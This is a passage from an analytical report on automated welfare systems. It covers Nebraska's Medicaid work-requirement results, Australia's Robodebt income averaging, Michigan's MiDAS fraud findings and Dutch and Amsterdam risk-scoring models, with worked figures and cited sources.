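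Under the national requirement, a person can lose coverage after one failed renewal, whereas Arkansas allowed three missed months. They can reapply at any time, however, instead of waiting until the next January. The state then checks recent months again, so someone who met the requirement but failed the first check may no longer meet it if they have since lost a job. The law also bars people who fail the requirement from the subsidies that make marketplace insurance, the most obvious alternative, affordable.

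### Proving that one is too sick to work

Medical frailty is the hardest part to automate. An agency can search medical claims for diagnoses, but a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether somebody can hold a job. Nebraska compiled an index of nearly 300 pages of diagnosis and procedure codes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), Drew Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, said the system looks for a diagnosis and for signs of severity, such as a hospital stay or an order for a wheelchair. He criticised other states' lists for including wrist splints or every diabetes code.

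The June rule is narrower still. During 2027, people can simply tell the state that they are too frail to work. Starting in 2028, they will have to prove that their condition keeps them from working, probably with a doctor's note. More than two dozen states sued to block the rule.

There is a case for a severity test, because many people with diabetes work full-time and exempting all of them would excuse people Congress meant to include. But an uninsured applicant may need a doctor's note to get the insurance that would pay for the doctor. For people already enrolled, a narrow code list does little harm as long as it is used only to grant exemptions and everyone it misses can still explain their condition in a signed statement. Once a signed statement is no longer enough, the people the list misses must find a doctor to confirm their condition.

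Nebraska officials told their advisory committee that they saw no need for significant changes to their process under the rule, according to minutes from Nebraska DHHS, the state's health department. Gonshorowski was less definite in July, when he was discussing with federal officials whether Nebraska's frailty checks met the new standard.

The work requirement can affect people who are plainly ill, such as Eli McCreary of Omaha. He was 64 when doctors found cancer in his right kidney in June 2026, and he also has diabetes and chronic lung disease. In NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), he says a hospital called to tell him he no longer had Medicaid and would have to pay for his appointments himself. When he phoned for help, he says, a call center worker told him he hadn't fulfilled his work requirement. He canceled a CT scan and other tests and postponed a cancer appointment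 by a month.

Reporters reviewed documents confirming the diagnosis, but the hospital declined to answer questions about his case, and his account does not show what the state's system had on file. One possibility is that a new cancer patient who has not yet spent a night in hospital lacks the signs of severity that the system checks for. Another is delay, because claims data show only care that providers have already billed. McCreary had also left an addiction treatment programme in March, which may have ended a separate exemption.

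### Nebraska's results through August

Nebraska was better placed than most states to go first because it runs its own eligibility system, while most states rely on outside companies. Its staff could write a query for everyone with at least $580 in monthly income without negotiating a contract change. Before the launch, the state expected to settle about 72 percent of cases from records such as medical claims and credit rating agency data, according to KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. By July, Gonshorowski put the figure at about 74 percent, varying by month.

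Nebraska applied the requirement to new applicants from May 1, 2026. People already enrolled faced it at their next renewal, starting with those whose coverage ended on or after July 31. Kawamoto and Reigle (2026) explained on the state's behalf in *Nebraska Medicaid Work Requirements* that anyone who renewed in May or June will not face it until 2027. The first results therefore cover only a small part of the roughly 70,000 people affected.

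Nebraska gave those results to its Medicaid Advisory Committee in September. The table draws on rates quoted by the state, counts from *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements* by Nebraska Appleseed, a legal advocacy group that opposes the policy, and Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026).

| Through August 2026 | New applicants | People renewing |
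|---|---|---|
| Passed, or kept coverage | 86% | 93% |
| Refused or removed over the requirement | 557 | 533 |
| Share of these refusals or removals due to missing information | 84% | 92% |

In total, 1,090 people lost coverage or failed to get it. Of every 100 people renewing, about 74 had their cases settled from records and seven lost coverage. That leaves about 26 who had to respond, so about a quarter of those lost coverage, though the two percentages may not cover exactly the same people. This matches the rate assumed for the invented state and is far lower than in Arkansas, where about three quarters of those who had to report lost coverage. Nebraska asks for proof at renewal instead of every month, and it has accepted people's own statements more readily than the federal rule will eventually allow.

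Of the 2,449 people who renewed through a qualifying activity, 97 percent qualified through income. Only about 75 qualified through hours, study or volunteering. Some people who studied or volunteered also earned $580, and the state may have counted them under income. But the small number also suggests that the other routes are hard to use. If so, the person with $380 in wages and 28 hours to prove is in a much weaker position than someone with $580, though the law treats both as compliant.

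About 61 percent of the people who kept their coverage were exempt from the work requirement, mainly as parents or because of frailty, so what happens to the frailty test in 2028 will affect many of them.

### The state's account and its critics'

A spokesperson for Nebraska's health department called the rollout "very successful", citing the 86 and 93 percent figures. Public Consulting Group, a contractor on the rollout, has also praised the state. Gonshorowski said that staff reviewed each denial several times before sending it. He supports the requirement because he thinks it can move people towards work, and he has been arranging for the state's labor department to help members find jobs.

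Joan Alker, who wrote the Georgetown analysis, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, arguing that the great majority of people who lost coverage lost it because of red tape, not because they failed to work. The headline of Galewitz (2026), *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, makes the same point.

The 92 percent figure does not prove that the people removed still qualified, because people with no job and no exemption also have little reason to reply. The Arkansas surveys found that nearly everyone subject to the rule already qualified, which makes it likely that many of the 533 people Nebraska removed did too, but nobody has counted them. The state could cheaply get much closer to an answer by checking employers' wage reports for the summer, which arrive some months later, to see how many of the people it removed had earned $580 in a qualifying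 month. That count would be a minimum, because it would miss cash workers and people with undocumented illnesses.

The state's 93 percent figure is accurate, but it includes the large majority who never had to do anything, so it measures how good the records are. A quarter of the people who did have to act lost coverage, and that share reflects how well the rest of the process works.

Less is known about applicants. Nebraska denied 557 over the work requirement and 4,434 for "any other reason". Many in the second group may have earned too much or lived in another state, but some may have given up when asked for documents, and Alker called on the state to report the reasons. The 86 percent pass rate appears to exclude this group. If the 557 are the other 14 percent, the state judged about 4,000 applicants on the work requirement, fewer than the 4,434 it turned away for other reasons. Nebraska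 Appleseed says confusion has also kept some eligible people from applying or renewing, which no state count would capture.

Gonshorowski's preferred warning sign is the number of appeals, which was zero in late July, before the state had removed anyone. The programme's host, Dan Gorenstein, pointed out that people who have lost faith in the system may never appeal, so a low number could mean that the decisions were right or that people had given up.

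Getting help appeared difficult. The state sent more than 75,000 letters, 38,000 text messages and 10,000 emails, yet the head of the state's health center association said the notices left many people unsure whether the rules applied to them. A Tradeoffs producer who tested the helpline waited about 30 minutes, was cut off once and had trouble with the Spanish-language line. The state had decided not to add staff for the work requirement, and the governor imposed a hiring freeze in July. The state budgeted $8.2 million over two years for contractors to carry out this and other Medicaid changes.

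Families USA's *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* argued that Nebraska should have run the system for a while before removing anyone. Arkansas chose to do that, planning to start in July 2026 but remove nobody until federal law required it. Gonshorowski answered the general complaint about haste with "Why wait?" Starting with a small state did limit the damage from early mistakes, but a trial period would have given officials the same information about missing documents without anyone losing insurance.

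Further changes in enrollment will be hard to track. According to Georgetown's tracker, Nebraska does not publish its own enrollment figures for the expansion group, and the federal figures arrive six months late. The insurers that run Medicaid plans for the state know sooner because they receive lists of the people removed.

Nebraska is also a favorable case because other states have larger populations and older systems. An executive at Conduent, a contractor that helps run several states' Medicaid systems, told the Associated Press that some states are vulnerable because their computers are decades old. Iowa's requirement took effect on December 1, 2026, so it has no results yet. Montana had also told KFF that it would start early.

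### The option to wait until July 2027

On November 13, 2026, CMS gave states an optional "hold harmless" period through June 30, 2027. A state that takes it must still check whether people meet the requirement, but will not deny or end anyone's coverage solely for failing it. CMS urged all states to use the data they have before asking people for documents, and to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting records. Dan Brillman, who heads Medicaid at the agency, said that if data show someone is working or exempt, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it."

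States have until December 11 to decide whether to delay enforcing the work requirement. On November 20, Casolo (2026) reported in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* that four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to do so. Four days later, the Associated Press put the number at about a dozen. Iowa told the agency that it would not use the extra time. North Carolina was undecided. Baxley (2026) reported in *NC mulls opportunity to delay Medicaid work requirements for six months* that a delay could mean new workflows and more training for the counties that process the state's cases.

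The hold-harmless period is narrower than a postponement of the work requirement. Connecticut will give people who may not meet the requirement a one-time extension of their coverage, according to Newsroom America's *Connecticut to Join Federal Hold-Harmless Period for New Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026), which carried the governor's announcement. The ordinary renewal rules still apply, so someone who sets aside the whole packet because of a confusing letter about work could presumably still lose coverage for not returning the income section.

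Six months of checks without removals would also let states measure their errors. Each state will know whom it would have removed, and those people will still be enrolled and easier to reach. A state could call a random sample of a few hundred, find out how many were working or ill, and fix the notices or the matching before July. CMS's announcement encourages this general kind of testing but does not require anyone to publish the results.

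Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have said they will try to repeal the changes, though President Trump could veto a repeal bill. Until that is settled, states have to keep spending on systems for a requirement that might not last.

### How many people may lose coverage

The forecasts measure different things. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the policy will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's version of the NPR story (2026). Other analysts cited by Tradeoffs expect 3 million to 8.6 million people to lose insurance by the end of 2028. In March 2026, the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, projected that enrollment among adults subject to the requirement would fall by 27 to 55 percent, depending on how states implement and soften it, according to Health Management Associates' *Work and Community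 Engagement and New Section 1115 Guidance* (2026).

If the Urban Institute's percentages applied to the whole expansion group of 20 million, between 5.4 million and 11 million people would lose Medicaid. Some of them would find a job with insurance or already have another option, which is one reason forecasts of enrollment losses are higher than forecasts of the increase in the uninsured. The law is the same in both of the Urban Institute's scenarios, so state administration alone could account for the difference of more than 5 million people.

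Nebraska's early results can be roughly compared with estimates of coverage loss. If 26 percent of those still enrolled have to respond at each renewal and 27 percent of them fail, about 7 percent of enrollees lose coverage each time, and about 25 percent of the original group would lose it after four renewals. If the records missed exactly the same people every time, the group at risk would shrink and the total loss would be about 19 percent. As one might expect of a state with unusually good records, both figures are below the 27 percent in the Urban Institute's most favorable scenario, though the higher one is only slightly below. Both are well below the consultancy Manatt Health's estimate that up to 30,000 Nebraskans, or about 43 percent of those affected, could lose Medicaid by 2028.

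The calculation leaves out people turned away when they apply and the stricter proof of frailty required from 2028, both of which would add to the losses. It also leaves out factors that would reduce them. Some people would return within months, and those who had learned how to answer one letter would probably manage the next. The first two months therefore neither confirm the larger forecasts nor give much reason to dismiss them.

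Supporters expect the requirement to save the federal government about $325 billion over ten years. The expansion group costs about $200 billion a year for 20 million people, or $10,000 each, so saving that much would mean covering roughly 3 million fewer people in an average year at today's prices. Some of them might leave because they found better jobs, as supporters hope, although no gain in employment was found in Arkansas or in the SNAP research in Virginia. The expected savings come largely from covering fewer people, so a state that verified nearly everyone from records and reached the rest by phone would save less money while keeping more eligible people insured.

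### SNAP's decline since 2025

The 2025 law also extended SNAP's existing work requirement to people aged 55 to 64 and to those caring for children aged 14 to 17, and this change is already in force in most of the country. SNAP participation fell 14 percent, from 41.7 million in June 2025, just before the law, to 35.9 million in August 2026. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted a slower decline.

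One explanation is that the law is working as written. It made more people subject to a time limit, and some of them do not work enough to stay on. Virginia's experience suggests large losses in the affected groups, including homeless people. Another explanation is that states had to rewrite their systems and notices quickly, while the prospect of paying for their own errors gave them a reason to demand more documents from everybody. People who drop out for either reason disappear from the participation figures, so the national total does not show how many left for each.

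Arizona helps distinguish the effect of the federal law from the effect of state implementation. About half as many people there use SNAP as in June 2025, and state officials attributed the drop to the state's own struggles to put the new requirements in place. The federal law is the same as elsewhere, and if Arizona had followed the national trend, 86 of every 100 participants would have remained instead of about 50, so most of its decline needs a local explanation. Local job markets and earlier exemptions from the time limit can also differ between states, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

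Arizona's high rate of automatic Medicaid renewals did not protect people on SNAP, partly because wage records cannot replace SNAP's interview or show a household's expenses. The Medicaid work requirement will likewise call for information that Arizona's existing data matches were not designed to provide.

The decline may also make Medicaid's checks harder. Another agency has recently verified the incomes of households on SNAP, and members who meet SNAP's work rules can use that to meet Medicaid's requirement. When an eligible family drops off SNAP over a missed interview, the Medicaid agency loses one of its better records of them. It is then more likely to send the family a letter at the next renewal.

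## Debts and fraud findings issued by computer

A Medicaid recipient who doesn't answer a renewal letter may lose future coverage, but in Australia and Michigan, people who didn't answer a letter could find that they owed the government money for benefits they had spent years earlier. In both systems, software compared what people had reported with other records. If the two didn't match, the agency treated the discrepancy as proof of a debt, or even of fraud, unless the person disproved it.

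This reverses the burden of proof. An applicant normally has to show that she qualifies, which is reasonable because she knows her own circumstances best. But when an agency claims that she owes money from years ago, the agency would normally have to prove it. If she has to disprove the claim instead, she must find old payslips or persuade a former employer to provide records. The agency may have legal power to demand the same records, but it no longer has any reason to use that power.

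*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the cases that had ended, challengers who obtained at least some of the evidence behind the decision won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Strong cases may attract better lawyers, who are better at getting evidence, so the gap doesn't show how much the evidence itself helped.

### How averaging creates a false debt

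Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Australian law sets each fortnight's benefit according to what the person earned in that fortnight. But the tax office often had only a yearly total from each employer, which Robodebt divided evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly reports no income. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$26,000 over the other 13. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so the A$7,150 she received was correct.

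Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. With that income, she would have qualified for only A$100 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. A 10 percent penalty, which Robodebt often added, brings the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

The result depends on the dates her employer gave the tax office. If the employer had reported that she started halfway through the year, all her pay would have fallen after she left the benefit and there would be no debt. But employers could report the whole financial year as the employment period. Checking the figures online might not have helped her, because the employer's name and the A$26,000 were correct. Nobody warned the people who confirmed such figures that the department would use their answers to calculate a debt, according to the inquiry's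 overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Peter Whiteford analyzed the robodebt scheme for the inquiry. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he points out that steady earnings are an especially poor assumption for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

### Deanna Amato's A$1.48

Deanna Amato was one of those students. She worked at a café during the 2011–12 tax year, began full-time study in February 2012 and received Austudy, a payment for students aged 25 or older. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which she and the government accepted, describes what happened next.

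The tax office recorded A$24,811 in earnings from her café work over 366 days, an average of A$949.05 a fortnight. In February 2018 a compliance officer used this average in place of the income she had reported for each fortnight from March 21 to June 26, 2012. This produced a debt of A$2,924.28 and a penalty of A$291.10.

The department had written to an address that Amato left in 2014. She no longer received a benefit, so she was not required to tell the department she had moved. The officer phoned her on two consecutive days, left messages, and raised the debt 53 minutes after the second call. That September the government took her entire tax refund, A$1,709.87. She learned of the debt from her accountant in January 2019.

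When she asked about it, another officer checked the calculation and noticed it included two weeks for which she had received no benefit. The officer reduced the debt to A$2,504.42 but kept the averaging. The department used its legal powers to ask the café and her bank for records only after Amato sued in June 2019. The café replied within a week and the bank within two. The records showed that the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 in two others.

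### How the scheme survived its warnings

The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had compared tax records with reported incomes for years. It used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and an officer would check each one, contact the person and, if necessary, get details from the employer. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three past years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. It was expected to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that its budget package was meant to save over five years.

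In 2014 the department tested averaging and found that just over 95 percent of the debts it produced differed from those staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that the method might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 proposal to ministers said the law would need to change. The version that went to Cabinet weeks later omitted averaging and falsely stated that the calculation of overpayments would not change.

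Most of this came to light through the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. She found that the head of Human Services knew the Cabinet paper was misleading and stayed silent. She also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal problem had disappeared.

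In pilots in 2015, about 60 percent of people didn't respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed. The department went ahead anyway, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week. To push people online, staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but in the letters it asked about work up to five years earlier. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

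By then newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts and about people who first heard of them from debt collectors. Several people accused of owing money died by suicide, and some of their families named the scheme as a factor. The commission concluded that the government should have stopped or drastically revised Robodebt at this point, but ministers defended it. The government also released victims' personal information to journalists to deter others from speaking out, according to *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, an analysis by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

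Oversight bodies failed to stop Robodebt. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, the Department of Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice and supplied a new opinion that income averaging was lawful "as a last resort". After the Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice, officials sent it with a false account of how the scheme had changed since. The Ombudsman's April report did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was sound.

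Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. On March 8, 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone was not enough evidence for a debt. The department didn't appeal. It corrected the individual cases and kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, but Social Services left the advice in draft.

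In 2019 two women took their cases to the Federal Court. After government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the first woman's debt, the department used other evidence to recalculate it to zero, hoping to end her case before a judge ruled on the method. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems, lists such strategic concessions, along with delay, among six typical institutional responses.

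Amato brought the second case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady fortnightly earnings. In November the government conceded, and the court declared her debt unlawful. The first internal warning was by then five years old, and Terry Carney (2019), a law professor and former tribunal member, noted that legal experts had explained the problem three years earlier.

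### Refunds and settlements

In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt that relied even partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totaling A$1.751 billion. The A$1.751 billion probably includes the repayments, because a Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, put all the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people.

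That November the government settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation. More than half of the recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The settlement came before the Royal Commission's findings, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

A judge approved the second settlement in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement covers about 125,000 people, with an average payment of A$3,800, and costs A$548.5 million in all. In September, Parliament passed a law so that the compensation would not reduce anyone's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

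SBS News puts the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. That roughly equals the cancelled debts plus the two settlements, so much of it is money the government was never owed.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud, which is more serious than saying they had been overpaid. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud and decide cases. The goals included efficiency, less fraud and more revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy (2024). The system cost $47 million and searched claims from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

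A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When MiDAS found a conflict in the records, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire with preset answers. One question asked whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, or if the software classified the answers as inadequate, it issued a finding of fraud by default. Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to check their online accounts.

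A finding of fraud ended any current benefits and could bring a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) acknowledges that the state seized paychecks and tax refunds to collect the money. In 2016 the state auditor found that many people had missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not notified them properly. The fraud finding was upheld in only 8 percent of the appeals that went ahead, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

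Michigan acknowledged a 93 percent error rate for fraud findings that no person had reviewed. In August 2017, the state's unemployment agency finished a wider review of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 percent of the fraud accusations.

These rates measure false findings of fraud, not false debts. A wage record can show that someone was overpaid, but not that they lied. In an earlier stage of the review, only 5 percent of the reversed cases involved no overpayment, and the agency owed refunds in 13 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Many of the others had probably been overpaid because of an honest mistake or a disputed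 fact.

The first major lawsuit ended in 2017, when the agency agreed to send fraud findings by mail as well as email and to delay collection during appeals. It also agreed to keep obtaining wage records that it could match to particular weeks. This suggests that Michigan had a problem similar to Australia's, since a quarterly wage total doesn't show which weeks a person worked.

In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in 2015, people whose money the state had seized sought compensation. The state fought the case until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs could recover money, then settled for $20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). Only people from whom the state first took money after a cutoff date could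 claim a share (Michigan Public, 2022).

*Cahoo* was a separate suit against agency officials and the companies that had built or worked on MiDAS. The 2019 ruling let a due process claim against the officials proceed but did not decide whether anyone was liable.

### What caused the failures

Robodebt's false debts came mainly from averaging income, not from bad data. Amato's employer had paid her A$24,811, and for years Human Services had used pay records like hers as a reason to open a file without producing debts on this scale. Robodebt did sometimes count the same earnings twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms, but fixing that would not have removed any of the false debts that came from averaging a correct total.

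A more basic fault lay in what the agencies inferred from the data. Australia inferred fortnightly earnings from a yearly total, and Michigan inferred dishonesty from a discrepancy or an unanswered questionnaire. A weak inference can still justify further inquiry. If the Australian department had written to the employer whenever a recipient didn't reply, a wrong average would only have led to another letter. But the department put the burden of proof on recipients, which let it treat a failure to reply as confirming the average, and its own pilots had shown that most people would not reply.

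The effect of removing staff is harder to judge. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in the online phase. Removing staff allowed the department to go from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week. But the minister restored a manual step in early 2017, and a human officer raised Amato's debt a year later. The officer had been instructed to treat the average as accurate enough if two phone calls failed and the file explained nothing. A reviewer who has to accept the formula can catch a duplicated employer, but not a debt that is false because of the formula itself. In Michigan, the reversal rate was lower for the wider review than for the findings no person had checked, which suggests that staff made somewhat fewer mistakes but still many.

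The savings target best explains why Australia ignored so many warnings. The other faults had known remedies, but contacting employers, hiring officers or dropping averaging would have reduced the projected savings. Revenue was also a goal in Michigan, though there is less evidence that it shaped the design. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms since then better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

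### The case for recovering money by computer

Governments overpay people, and finding the overpayments by hand is slow. Human Services would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 discrepancies at its old rate of 20,000 files a year. Michigan's unemployment agency recently had an improper payment rate of 21 percent, against a goal of less than 10 percent, according to News From The States. It recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, and closed most of them partly through rules in MiDAS.

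The Australian department also defended Robodebt's accuracy by saying that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. But that figure includes debts calculated by averaging, so it cannot show that averaging was accurate.

The old reviews had also started with the largest and most likely overpayments, so they had probably recovered most of the money. The Royal Commission doubted that many of the remaining debts were worth pursuing years later. Nobody knows how many of those debts, once checked against people's payslips, were smaller than the cost of collecting them.

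The Michigan figures give the defense more support, since many of the reversed cases probably did involve an overpayment. But the agency could have asked for that money back without accusing people of fraud or imposing a fourfold penalty.

Software could have done much of this work without reversing the burden of proof. It could have picked out the most suspicious cases and, when a person didn't answer, asked the employer how much it had paid them each fortnight. In 2014 Human Services staff had promoted averaging partly to spare employers and other third parties this paperwork. The café's reply in Amato's case suggests the burden on employers could be small, although some businesses will have closed or lost their records. The agency would then have had to drop the claim and leave some real overpayments uncollected, as other creditors must when they cannot prove a debt.

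## Risk scores that choose whom to investigate

Before Robodebt, Australian officials checked only the files judged most suspicious. Many agencies now use a risk score to choose which files to check.

### How a score is built

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications, is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code and internal reports. The journalists describe the model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

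Developers train a risk score on past cases whose outcomes the agency knows, and they decide which of those cases count as positive. For the SNAP scores described earlier, a positive case is one with a large enough payment error. In Amsterdam, it was an application that staff had judged "investigation worthy", a judgment the city admitted was partly subjective. A model trained on such judgments predicts what investigators will conclude, including their mistakes.

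The next step is to choose the features, the facts about each case from which the model calculates a score. Smart Check used 15. None stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, but a permitted fact can indirectly reveal a forbidden one, as a postcode may reveal ethnicity. Finally, the agency sets a cutoff score. Amsterdam sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator.

A cutoff that works on the training cases can fail on live ones if a smaller share of them deserve investigation. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases were positives, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 percent of people. Suppose a cutoff catches 60 percent of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 25 percent of the others. If 500 of 1,000 applications deserve it, the model flags 300 correctly and 125 wrongly, so 71 percent of its flags are right. If only 70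 of 1,000 do, it flags 42 correctly and about 232 wrongly, so 15 percent of its flags are right.

### How selection can become a decision

Unlike an eligibility decision, a risk score does not by itself deny or end anyone's benefits. Amsterdam did not reject applications just because its model had flagged them. Being selected for investigation still burdens applicants, since the city's investigators could demand bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes.

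A risk score that chooses whom to investigate also determines who goes without money if the agency stops paying during the investigation. The score has much the same effect if the investigation demands proof that hardly anyone can supply. If nine in ten honest households would fail such a test, a score that selects 1,000 of them would cause 900 to lose their benefits. The agency would see a 90 percent success rate and might conclude that its score was excellent. If it trained its next model on those results, the model would learn to select similar households.

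### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on estimates, and settles the amount after the year ends. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for review. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring cases without being told why the scores were high.

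One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign nationals living legally in the Netherlands can receive the benefit, so the office needed to know about their right of residence but did not need to treat foreign nationality as a sign of risk. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the office's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax office €2.75 million.

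The score selected only some of the victims. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and in one case they stopped payments to about 300 families. Parents had to account for all their childcare costs, however they had been selected. They could lose the benefit for the entire year over a missing signature or a small unpaid share of the bill.

Suppose a parent reported €12,000 in childcare costs and received 80 percent of it, or €9,600. If she could prove only €11,500, she was entitled to €9,200 and had been overpaid €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the office could demand the whole €9,600, 24 times the overpayment. If it also decided she had acted with intent or gross negligence, it could refuse her an affordable payment plan. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

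The courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest administrative court, reversed its position and allowed proportionate repayment. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that officials, lawmakers and judges had contributed to violating basic principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on January 15, 2021, but Rutte won the election that March and stayed in office.

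Compensating the parents has taken longer than the model was in use. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and had spent about €6.9 billion on the compensation programme, according to written answers to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. These two kinds of payment total just over €1.7 billion. The rest includes help with debts, further damages and the cost of running the programme.

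The recovery office has been slow and often wrong. Its quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised. By the end of 2025, judges had set it 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083. About 19,000 parents had applied for damages beyond the standard payment by March 2026, and the state had settled 3,300 of those claims. The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027. The foundation that handles many of the claims was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and would need at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

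The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC cited seven people closely involved in the assessments who said the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). That would be close to half of the total and at least €600 million in compensation, which the finance ministry is not reclaiming. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The state may therefore have required too little proof when it recognised victims, after earlier demanding perfect proof from parents.

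Children's claims are also unresolved. Officials had promised to re-examine the files of children removed from affected families but will not do so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). In a ruling published on November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. The following week, three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

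The Hague district court had already ruled against a different Dutch risk system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), in February 2020. SyRI combined data from several government bodies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud, and agencies had used it in poorer neighborhoods. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The court accepted that fighting fraud with new technology was a legitimate aim and did not forbid risk scores in general.

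### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it did investigate, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. Fairness has several possible definitions, and the first version of Smart Check gave different answers depending on which one the city used:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
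| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

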